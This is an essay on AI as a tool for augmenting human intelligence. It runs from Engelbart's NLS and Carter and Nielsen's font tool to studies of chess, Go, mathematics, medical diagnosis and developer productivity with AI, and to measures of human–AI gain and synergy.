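Engelbart pictured a person's abilities as a hierarchy, in which small ones combine into larger ones. Writing a memo involves planning, composing and distributing it, and composing it involves forming letters with a pencil. The memo may be a small part of organising a committee. At every level, the person also has to decide what to do next, which takes up the same limited attention as the work. Engelbart compared this to a building project in which one overworked person is both the main contractor and every subcontractor.

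An improvement in one part of the hierarchy can lead to improvements in others. Engelbart imagined an electric typewriter with a pen-like reader, which the writer could sweep across old text to have the machine retype it. Besides saving typing, this would make it quick to rearrange a draft, so the writer could put down thoughts in any order and sort them out later. They could then keep track of a more complicated argument and maintain files that would previously have been too much trouble to update. His idea was similar to copy and paste, which has changed how people write.

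Engelbart's colleagues had joked that he was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term he credited to Ashby. He at first rejected the term because he did not expect to make anybody's brain more intelligent, but he later decided that it fitted. He argued that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person, language, tools and methods. Unlike Ashby's machine, which could find an answer while the person waited, Engelbart's system needs the person to take part, because the key decision comes from their understanding.

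This also gives a way past the ceiling of 6.7, which assumes that the thinking time stays fixed at 0.15. Engelbart expected better concepts and notations to improve the thinking, and the improved thinking to produce better methods for using the computer. He complained that most people imagined only the first round of gains, but he had no measurements to show how large the later rounds would be.

### The pencil and the brick

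Engelbart suspected that the tools people use to handle symbols affect the concepts they develop. He could not easily test this by inventing a better tool, so he tried a worse one. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to typing and ordinary handwriting. Writing with the brick was slower and less precise, and anyone in a hurry had to write larger. Writing the same passage twice tired the hand and arm.

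Engelbart then asked what civilisation would have been like if every pencil had been as heavy as a brick. He thought that the record keeping behind commerce and government would probably have been very different, and that society would have developed differently as a result. The effort of calculating and writing out careful arguments would also have discouraged people from experimenting with sophisticated new concepts. Even written symbols would probably have had shapes that took less effort to draw.

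As expected, the experiment shows that a bad tool makes writing slow and tiring. The rest of the argument is a plausible thought experiment. People with heavy pencils might have relied more on memory or hired scribes. It also doesn't follow that making a good tool better will improve thinking by a similar amount, since a pencil is already so light that halving its weight wouldn't improve anyone's mathematics.

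### Using the tools to improve the tools

Engelbart's research plan depended on an idea he called "regeneration" and later "bootstrapping". Researchers who study how to solve complex problems are solving a complex problem too, so they can use whatever they invent. Better tools should help them make still better ones. For example, if each round made the next 10 per cent more productive, output would double in about eight rounds.

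Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. They could work on realistic problems alone, they already used computers, and their work had an unusually clear test in whether the program ran. The research itself also required a lot of programming. He proposed letting a group of four to six people work on improving their own programming. He had earlier favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but he now thought that a quick, rough version would teach them more. If nobody could see an obvious gain after a year or so, it would be time for a more scientific approach.

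This was a sensible way to start but a poor way to find out how well the system worked, because the people judging the tools had built them and had spent years getting used to them. Programmers also tend to improve things that matter to programmers. Engelbart anticipated that problem and proposed a separate team to adapt the tools for other professions, starting with a general kit that users could extend to suit their own work.

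Bootstrapping doesn't guarantee that people improve. In Engelbart's version, each round is supposed to leave the researchers more capable. A company that uses its AI model to build the next one is also bootstrapping, but the process may go faster if the researchers do less.

### The oN-Line System and the 1968 demonstration

By 1968 Engelbart's group had turned much of the plan into a working computer system, the oN-Line System (NLS). *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes 12 workstations connected to one shared computer, each with a screen, a keyboard, a mouse and a small handset with five keys. The keys could be pressed in 31 different combinations, which let a user type with one hand while pointing with the other. The researchers thought the handset became worthwhile after about five hours of practice, and that users' skill kept growing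 after that.

The language part of the system was the way people wrote. Users broke their text into short numbered statements, arranged like an outline, and could link any statement to any other. One command hid everything below a certain level of the outline, another cut each statement to its first line, and a filter showed only statements with particular content, such as "memory" within four words of "allocation". A skilled user might change the view several times in a few seconds. Engelbart and English reported, mostly from their own experience, that people disliked reading text in this form at first and later came to prefer it.

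The group also worked out methods to go with the software. They wrote their plans, notes and reports in the system and kept revising them as the project changed. For meetings, they set six screens into a square table for 20 people, and experimented with recording the agenda, decisions and progress as they talked. The Doug Engelbart Institute writes that by 1968 the team used NLS for all aspects of its knowledge work. In their 1968 paper, however, Engelbart and English present working entirely on line as a goal, and say that the latest version of the system was only just becoming operational.

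Engelbart showed NLS to a computer conference in San Francisco in December 1968. He sat at a workstation on stage while a projector put his display on a screen 22 feet wide. *Doug's 1968 Demo*, the outline he displayed during the demonstration, lists the main parts. He edited text, changed views and followed links from a map of his route home from work. He shared his screen over a video connection with colleagues at the Menlo Park laboratory, one of whom demonstrated how to retrieve information with and without knowing where it was. Another presented the system's software, which the group had written and documented in NLS.

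The film of the event, *A research center for augmenting human intellect, lecture by Doug Engelbart* (1968), runs 99 minutes and includes the first public showing of the mouse. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Irby recalls that he didn't know what to expect and was "completely blown away". He cornered English, the engineer who had organised the technical side, and offered to help.

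The demonstration showed that the system worked and that practised users could do impressive things with it, but it did not measure whether they solved problems better than equally talented people with paper and telephones. The group did run experiments on the mouse, which was faster and more accurate than a light pen or a joystick for pointing to things on the screen. That result is useful, but it covers only one artifact, several levels below understanding a complex problem in the hierarchy.

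### What chat interfaces leave out

Engelbart's laboratory later declined. The mouse, windows and links spread almost everywhere, but the methods and training mostly did not. A basic chat interface has a box to type in and a scroll of replies, and people can use it without learning anything first.

Chat does offer question answering, which NLS lacked. Engelbart and English wrote that such a service would undoubtedly help people study their files. A current model can answer questions about a long document, point out contradictions and draft a reply. As an artifact, it is far more capable than anything described in the 1962 report.

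The language component is weaker. An NLS user who wanted an overview could hide the lower levels of an outline, see their own top-level statements word for word, and bring back the rest with a keystroke. A chat user can ask for a summary, but the model writes new text, which may leave out an important exception. The conversation is also one long scroll, so a user may have to go back through 40 messages about formatting to find an important decision. Some products put an editable document beside the chat, which restores part of what is missing.

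Users of chat assistants mostly have to find their own methods. Engelbart's group agreed on conventions and changed them together, so the whole group could adopt one person's good idea. Chat users each work out when to ask for criticism instead of a draft, or how to split up a large problem, and many never share what they learn. The page of instructions in Karpathy's LLM wiki is a small exception, because the user and the model work out a method together and write it down.

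Requiring no training is a large advantage. NLS served a dozen workstations in one laboratory, and a tool that demands weeks of practice will never reach most of the people who could benefit from it. Somebody who wants to know how long to boil an egg should not have to take a course. But for a lawyer or a biologist who uses a model every day for years, even 50 hours of practice would be short compared with the time they spend using it. Learning the controls would probably take little of that practice. The harder skills are deciding which parts of a problem to work on themselves and recognising a convincing answer that is wrong.

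In a fictional tour of a future laboratory, Engelbart described a program that reviewed the record of how someone had built an argument and picked out the steps that had contributed most and least. The researchers there used the results in their planning reviews to improve their methods. A chat transcript is a record of this kind, and a user could ask a model to review it in the same way, but a basic chat window doesn't prompt users to do so.

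## Getting an answer or gaining a new way to think

Engelbart expected people with better tools to develop better concepts, but he said little about what a computer would have to do to bring that about. Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, made the idea more specific by distinguishing two ways of using a machine. In cognitive outsourcing, a person gives the machine a problem, such as where an artillery shell will land or what the best move is in a game of Go, and gets back an answer. In cognitive transformation, the person gets a new concept or operation from the machine and then uses it in their own thinking.

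People get most of the tools they think with from others, including words, maps and algebra. In 1637 Descartes explained how to turn geometry into algebra and back, so anyone who learned his method could study a curve by rearranging an equation. On a smaller scale, software can also let people have thoughts that nobody could have had before it existed. For example, an experienced Photoshop user looks at a photograph and thinks of applying the clone stamp (which copies one part of a picture over another) to a particular layer.

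### A dial for boldness

Carter and Nielsen's main example is a tool for designing fonts. A 64-by-64-pixel picture of a letter takes 4,096 numbers to describe, one for each pixel. The tool's neural network, trained on more than 50,000 fonts, draws the same picture from 40 numbers, called latent variables, and changing them changes the font.

To make a bolding tool, the user picks some bold fonts and some ordinary ones. The program averages the 40 latent numbers of the bold fonts, does the same for the ordinary fonts, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a list of 40 differences, v. To make a new font bolder, the program takes its latent numbers, z, and calculates

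z′ = z + αv

where α sets the amount of bolding. The network then draws the letter from z′.

Suppose there were only two latent numbers, and the bold fonts averaged (0.9, 0.2) and the ordinary ones (0.3, 0.1). Then v would be (0.6, 0.1). With α at 0.5, a font at (0.2, 0.5) would move to (0.5, 0.55), and a negative α would make it lighter. (The real tool uses a slightly more complicated kind of addition, because its model keeps every list of latent numbers at the same overall length.)

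Averaging works because the bold fonts differ in many ways that tend to cancel out, leaving the boldness they share. It goes wrong if the two groups also differ in some other way. Carter and Nielsen mention face models in which adding a smile also made the face look more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training photographs. Similarly, someone who chose only sans-serif fonts as their bold examples would get a dial that also removed serifs.

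A beginner would probably make a letter bolder by thickening it all round, which soon fills in the hole at the top of a capital A. Professional designers lower the crossbar and thicken the inside of the strokes more slowly than the outside to keep the letter legible. The network learned to do this from its examples, without being programmed to. A user who moves the dial back and forth can watch the crossbar drop and may work out why. Users can also make their own dials by choosing five to ten fonts that have some quality and five to ten that lack it. Carter and Nielsen thought that users would absorb such operations and start using them to think about fonts.

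The results were crude. At heavy settings the edges became rough and the serifs began to vanish, and many fonts had a capital Q with no tail. Using the same v for every font was also a weakness, since designers make serif and sans-serif fonts bolder in different ways. Carter and Nielsen expected better methods to replace theirs within a few years, and they were right. People now change an image by describing the change to a model in words. The fonts are much better, but someone who types "make it bolder" gets a finished letter and has no dial to play with, so in that respect the newer method is closer to outsourcing.

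### Whether the user learns anything

The interface designer Bret Victor read a draft of the essay and objected to most of it in a reply, *Is this the civilization we really want?* (Victor, 2017). Carter and Nielsen had written that the bolding tool made the designers' principle available to the user. Victor asked whether the user was getting the principle or just the bolded font. He argued that a tool augments someone's intelligence only if it leaves them with a better understanding of what they are working on. The published essay kept the sentence he had questioned but dropped the word "automatically".

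Victor quoted the computer scientist Alan Kay, who compares most computers to cars and wishes they were more like bicycles. A bicycle amplifies the rider's effort, while a driver's muscles wither. Fast (2019), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, summarises a similar distinction drawn by the mathematical biologist David Krakauer. People can internalise complementary artifacts, such as the abacus and Arabic numerals, and so benefit from them even when they aren't there. Competitive artifacts, such as satnavs and calculators, help people who have them to hand but leave them no better, or even worse, at doing the job alone.

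Krakauer's distinction is easier to test than Carter and Nielsen's, because a researcher can take the tool away and see what the person can do without it. But it classifies tools, and a tool's effect on a person's abilities depends much on how they use it. A driver who studies the satnav's map before setting off and tries to remember the route may get to know a new city quite well. An abacus does little for the mental arithmetic of someone who has used it only twice.

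Carter and Nielsen report no test of what users of the font tool learned. They also concede that the crossbar principle is only implicit in the model, and that it would be better if the interface made it explicit. Victor seems to be right on this point. An attentive user might learn something about type design from the dial, but a user in a hurry would just take the font.

Some of Victor's other objections are weaker now. He once used the typeface Optima in a design at Apple, and his boss told him that the company was not an Italian restaurant. A model trained only on the pixels of 50,000 fonts has no information about such associations. Current models are trained on a great deal of text about how people use typefaces, so a designer can get a warning about Optima from them.

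Victor also argued that invention means leaving behind what people currently find natural, whereas the font tool keeps its user among plausible fonts. Carter and Nielsen reply that much design work recombines good existing practice, and that an interface could include operations that deliberately produce unusual results. They agree with him that important new representations tend to look strange. When Richard Feynman presented his diagrams of interacting particles at a workshop in 1948, he mystified the audience, who much preferred Julian Schwinger's conventional algebra. Physicists later found the diagrams more powerful. A developer who judged interfaces only by whether beginners liked them immediately would have rejected Feynman's diagrams.

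Victor asked what would be left for people to do if machines discovered the deep principles and presented them. At the time, no font tool came close to discovering anything that designers didn't know, but in chess and Go, machines already played far better than the best humans.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from it that no human player had and teach them to grandmasters.

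They represented a concept in much the same way as the bolding tool does, as a direction v in the network's internal space. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for the simplest v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal activity along the preferred and rejected lines. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so v stands for something that the better line has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

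Schut and colleagues discarded most of the candidate concepts in two stages. They first checked whether they could teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both stages.

The four grandmasters in the study were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, covering three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no name or explanation for any concept.

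In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero would have moved it two squares further, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then pulled it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour works because Black's pawn move weakens the shelter around the king. In one continuation, this lets White give up the queen and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea clever. They solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two out of four afterwards.

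All four players improved. Three raised their scores out of 12 from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7, and from 3 to 5, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it.

With four players, though, a few lucky puzzles would make a large difference. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small. If each concept counts once, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32 for any scores that fit their summary. Even with an error of 0.32, the gain would probably be more than luck.

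A harder problem, which Schut and colleagues acknowledge, is that the players may just have learned to look for strange moves. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they compared it with a copy that had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the copy improved much less. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters. A second group of players studying random positions would have done much to settle the question, but few players are this strong.

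### Human Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more people. AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and strong programs became freely available the following year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and compare it with the chance after KataGo's own choice.

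The quality of play had hardly changed in 66 years, then rose sharply. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a related study in which the average move improved by more than half a percentage point within a year of the first free program, and by about two points in under two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

The professionals could have improved just by memorising the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would not help. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's first choice, and those moves got better too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99% of games had followed a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's recommendations. Memorising whole sequences therefore cannot fully explain the improvement,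 though players could still have memorised common patterns of stones and the program's usual response to them.

Players also became better at experimenting. Before 2016, moves that departed from all previously recorded games scored on average 0.61 points lower than familiar moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, the gap was 0.09 points.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs were responsible. *Computers and chess masters* describes the most convincing evidence, which comes from another study. Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new software did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

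Some of the improvement surely came from copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program, and suggests that players are copying the program's solutions and passing them on. But students have always learned from stronger players by copying them, so this is only weak evidence against the finding.

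People still play go far less well than the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a later version, and says that no human has passed 3,900. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. The professionals learned a lot from the programs but didn't become useful partners for them. Carter and Nielsen had expected something like this, and thought that learning to play well would be worthwhile anyway.

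Carter and Nielsen give asking for the best move in Go as an example of outsourcing, but professionals repeatedly asked a program that question and got better at Go. They had to play their next game without the program, so they had a strong reason to work out why its moves were good. Most people who use AI at work, such as an accountant with an AI assistant, will still have it tomorrow, so they have much less reason to work out why its answers are good.

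### Machines that explain themselves

AlphaZero and the Go programs show people good moves, but players have to work out why the moves are good. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a machine that makes a scientific discovery should be able to teach it. The paper uses a scale from the AI researcher Donald Michie. A weak learner gets better at predicting, a strong learner also puts what it has learned into symbols, and an ultra-strong learner explains it so that people perform measurably better than if they had studied the data themselves. On this view, the best test of an explanation is whether it enables scientists to solve problems or design experiments that they couldn't before.

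*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that explanations from language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to learn from. Participants trained on electrical circuits and then faced two new subjects with the same underlying structure. Some learned by themselves, some with explanations from a system that used language models, and some with short explanations by human experts. Language models ought to be good at this kind of teaching, since they write fluently and can adapt to the reader. They have improved a great deal since the study, so the result may not last.

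*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) gave novice tutors written guidance before they replied to students' mistakes. In some of the guidance, a model had put experts' unspoken know-how into words. This is useful work, but the knowledge came from people, so the paper doesn't show that a model can teach something no person knows.

### Proofs that arrive before the understanding

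Mathematicians now face Victor's question. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI companies were harming the subject by using its famous problems as benchmarks. They wrote that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. It used to be a good proxy because whoever solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will announce results faster than anyone can do this work, and that the chain by which mathematicians teach one another will break. They accept that AI could also speed up understanding.

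The Jacobian conjecture shows how quickly a result can now arrive. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map always reverses the first. For example, the map that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and turning (u, v) into (u − v², v) reverses it.

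The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample on 20 July 2026, and that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. Computer-checked proofs that it works appeared the same day. The next day, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to have been found by brute force.

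Mathematicians knew within a day that the conjecture was false, but explaining the counterexample has taken longer. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen later showed that some simple properties account for which combinations of variables appear in the map, but they could not explain the coefficients.

The counterexample is still valuable, because anyone trying to prove the conjecture in three dimensions can stop. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, defends such results in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they don't fully understand, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages that no individual can take in. If a computer has verified a proof, people can use the theorem now and decide later how much of the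 proof is worth understanding. He adds that finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it.

Satellite navigation is also a standard example of Krakauer's competitive artifacts. Nguyen is right about a ship's captain, who wants to know where the ship is and doesn't need to enjoy finding out. An engineer who needs a theorem is in a similar position. It is less clear that the comparison works for mathematicians, many of whom took up the subject to understand it.

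Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, declined to sign the declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he says that some mathematicians want understanding mainly to solve problems, others want to solve problems mainly to understand, and neither group is wrong. But he agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by writing out the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61, which in turn have differences of 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He found that taking differences of nth powers n times always gives the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. He never got near proving the theorem, but his attempt helped him understand difference sequences much better when a teacher covered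 them years later, a benefit that a child who asked a model for the proof would have missed.

If understanding is the goal, mathematicians could reward it more than they do. Levent Doğan, whose criticism of the declaration appears alongside Nguyen's, points out that universities have spent decades judging people by the papers they produce, and finds it strange to blame machines for being good at producing them. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes videos about mathematics, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how somebody might have come up with an idea. Unlike a proof, which starts with definitions, a motivated explanation can start with a simple attempt that fails, and it introduces a definition only once the reader can see what problem it solves. Sanderson admits that no software will ever check such an explanation the way it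 checks a proof.

*Illustration beyond Proof* (Stange and Harriss, 2026) makes a similar case for pictures, computer graphics and other ways of presenting mathematics to the senses. These are closer to what Carter and Nielsen had in mind, because a good picture can become something people think with.

### Agents that show their work

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) want AI researchers to work on the technical problems that collaboration raises. They think the field neglects these problems because it judges agents almost entirely by their final output. Among other things, they propose "white box" agents that would show their sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and intermediate work, so that a person could step in at any point.

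Unger and Narayanan illustrate this with an imaginary world that has no open-source software. Programmers write source code, which people can read and edit, and another program turns it into a binary, the instructions that the computer runs. In the imaginary world, coding agents have learned to produce binaries directly. A programmer could run the result but could not see how it worked or change one part of it. Unger and Narayanan think that such agents would replace programmers, whereas agents that write source code can make them more capable. In their view, many other professions are now being offered the equivalent of binaries, results that people can use but cannot inspect or edit.

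Part of the reason is a shortage of data. Public code repositories record how programs developed, revision by revision. Law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable public record. A model that has seen a thousand finished Renaissance paintings, but none of the sketches and corrections, can produce another painting but can't explain the steps of making it. Companies are now rushing to record how people in other professions work, mostly to automate that work. Unger and Narayanan point out that these recordings could also be used to train agents that work more openly.

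The chess study gives their proposal some support, since the grandmasters learned from the lines AlphaZero had calculated as well as from its chosen moves. But visible steps are not enough. A mathematician can inspect every line of a computer-checked proof and still have no idea why the theorem is true. Source code has the same problem when an agent writes 20,000 lines overnight. A useful white box agent would have to pick out the few steps that matter and explain them in terms its user already understands, which is roughly what Sanderson wants from mathematicians.

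Unger and Narayanan also want agents that respond quickly enough for live work. They observe that nobody would call it a conversation if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes to think about every question. The font tool ran in a web browser, and much of its appeal was that a user could try an idea and see the result at once. A model that answers in two seconds may be less accurate because it has less time to check its work. Somebody who wants a famous conjecture settled can wait for a polished answer, but a rough answer that can be corrected straight away is often more useful to somebody who is still working out what they want.

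## Measuring how much people gain

To find out whether an AI system makes somebody more capable, researchers need three scores on the same task: the person's score alone (H), the AI's score alone (A) and the person's score with the AI (C). The augmentation gain is how much better the person does with the AI than without it:

gain = C − H

Synergy compares the pair with whichever of them does better alone:

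synergy = C − max(H, A)

Suppose a person scores 70 out of 100 on a test, an AI scores 90, and the person using the AI scores 84. The gain is 84 − 70 = +14, and the synergy is 84 − 90 = −6. An advocate of augmentation can correctly point out that the AI made the person much better at the task, and an advocate of automation can correctly reply that the AI scored higher without the person.

Gain is the right measure when a person will do the task anyway, perhaps because the law requires a doctor's signature. Synergy matters when someone can choose between the person, the AI and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) notes that people who talk about the potential of human–AI teams usually expect synergy, since otherwise they could just use the better of the two. Neither measure includes the cost of the person's time or shows how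 well the person would do if they later lost the AI.

Ordinary benchmarks report only A. Some add a human score, which shows whether the person or the AI does better alone, but not how well they would do together. In the example, H and A would be the same whether the pair had scored 75 or 95.

The 84 may look odd, since the person could have got 90 by accepting every answer the AI gave. Suppose the test has 100 questions and the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. On average they would both be right on 63 questions and both wrong on 3. Only the AI would be right on 27, and only the person on 7. Somebody who always knew which answer to trust would score 97. The person who scored 84 chose correctly on 21 of the 34 questions where exactly one of them was right, and deferring to the AI every time would have got 27 of those. To achieve any synergy, then, the person has to judge the AI's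 answers correctly about four times in five. (Real mistakes tend to overlap, because some questions are hard for everybody, and that leaves less room for synergy.)

### The average over several hundred experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported all three scores. To combine tests with different scales, they divided each difference by the spread of the scores, which gives a number called Hedges' g. The average gain was 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a typical person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. The average synergy was −0.23, so a person and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

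Synergy varied with the type of task, averaging −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons, and the true value could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts that people can leave to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

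Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Synergy averaged +0.46 when the person was better and −0.54 when the AI was. One group of researchers tested both situations with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, a gain of 14 points and a synergy of −4. At identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so both the gain and the synergy were +9. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. They didn't test this, but it fits the arithmetic above.

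These averages leave out tasks that the person or the AI could not do alone, because those tasks have no solo score for comparison. This is a serious omission for the case for augmentation, since Engelbart particularly wanted people to solve problems they could not solve at all before.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI alone, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. The average gain was 0.53 and the average synergy was −0.35. The margins of error on this synergy figure and the earlier one overlap a good deal, so the difference doesn't show that teams are getting worse.

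Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone, so most researchers who study people with AI can't tell whether the person helped. Most benchmark developers have a similar problem, since they can't tell whether the AI would help a person. Gains and synergy were both larger when the person and the AI divided up the work. Gains were also larger when the AI explained itself, which had made no significant difference in the 2024 review. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains. This can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing small studies, so 0.53 may be somewhat too high.

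### Physicians with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a trial in which the AI did very well but the people using it hardly benefited. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 were attending physicians and 24 were residents, who are still in training, and each had an hour for up to six cases. Graders who did not know which physicians had used the model marked the diagnosis, the reasoning for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

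*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that physicians' median score on a set of cases was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If we take the medians at face value, the gain was 2 points and the synergy was −16, since physicians using GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone.

Nobody knows why, though Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test any of these explanations. It was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain, −4 to 8 points, rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The written cases already included the patient's history and examination findings, so GPT-4 working alone did not have to gather either, and mistakes in gathering them can lead to a wrong diagnosis.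 The result therefore supports letting a model diagnose written cases more than it supports replacing physicians. GPT-4 is also several generations old now.

### Developers who thought they were faster

METR's trial of software developers in early 2025 is well known because AI slowed them down and they didn't notice. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When they could, they mostly used the Claude models of the time in Cursor, a code editor with AI features.

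The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers predicted fairly accurately which tasks would take longest, and were wrong mainly about the effect of AI.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting and checking output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The AI was often less useful to them than it would have been to a newcomer, because they knew their projects extremely well and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

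The trial was unusual because its tasks were fixed before a coin flip decided whether developers could use AI. When they could, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour they had expected a task to take, so a study that counted lines of code would have reported a large benefit. The same problem arises at Anthropic, where staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still estimates that, if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, coding agents more than double a researcher's output there, though some of his colleagues disagree.

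The 2025 trial used models that are now long out of date, and METR tried to repeat it. Starting in August 2025, 57 developers, including ten from the original trial, worked on more than 800 tasks, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

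METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger than it measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

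A reanalysis supports METR's suspicion. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a saving of 6% across all tasks, but 12% on those where the developer had predicted that AI would help a lot, which are the kind of tasks people were holding back.

Even when AI does save one developer time, it may create problems for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from 22,000 developers that the company Faros AI published in May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the rate of incidents had all grown several times faster than their output. A company that measured only how quickly developers finished their own tasks would have missed these problems.

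### Hours that scientists say they save

Researchers have mostly studied AI's effect on scientists by asking scientists about it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that scientists believe AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

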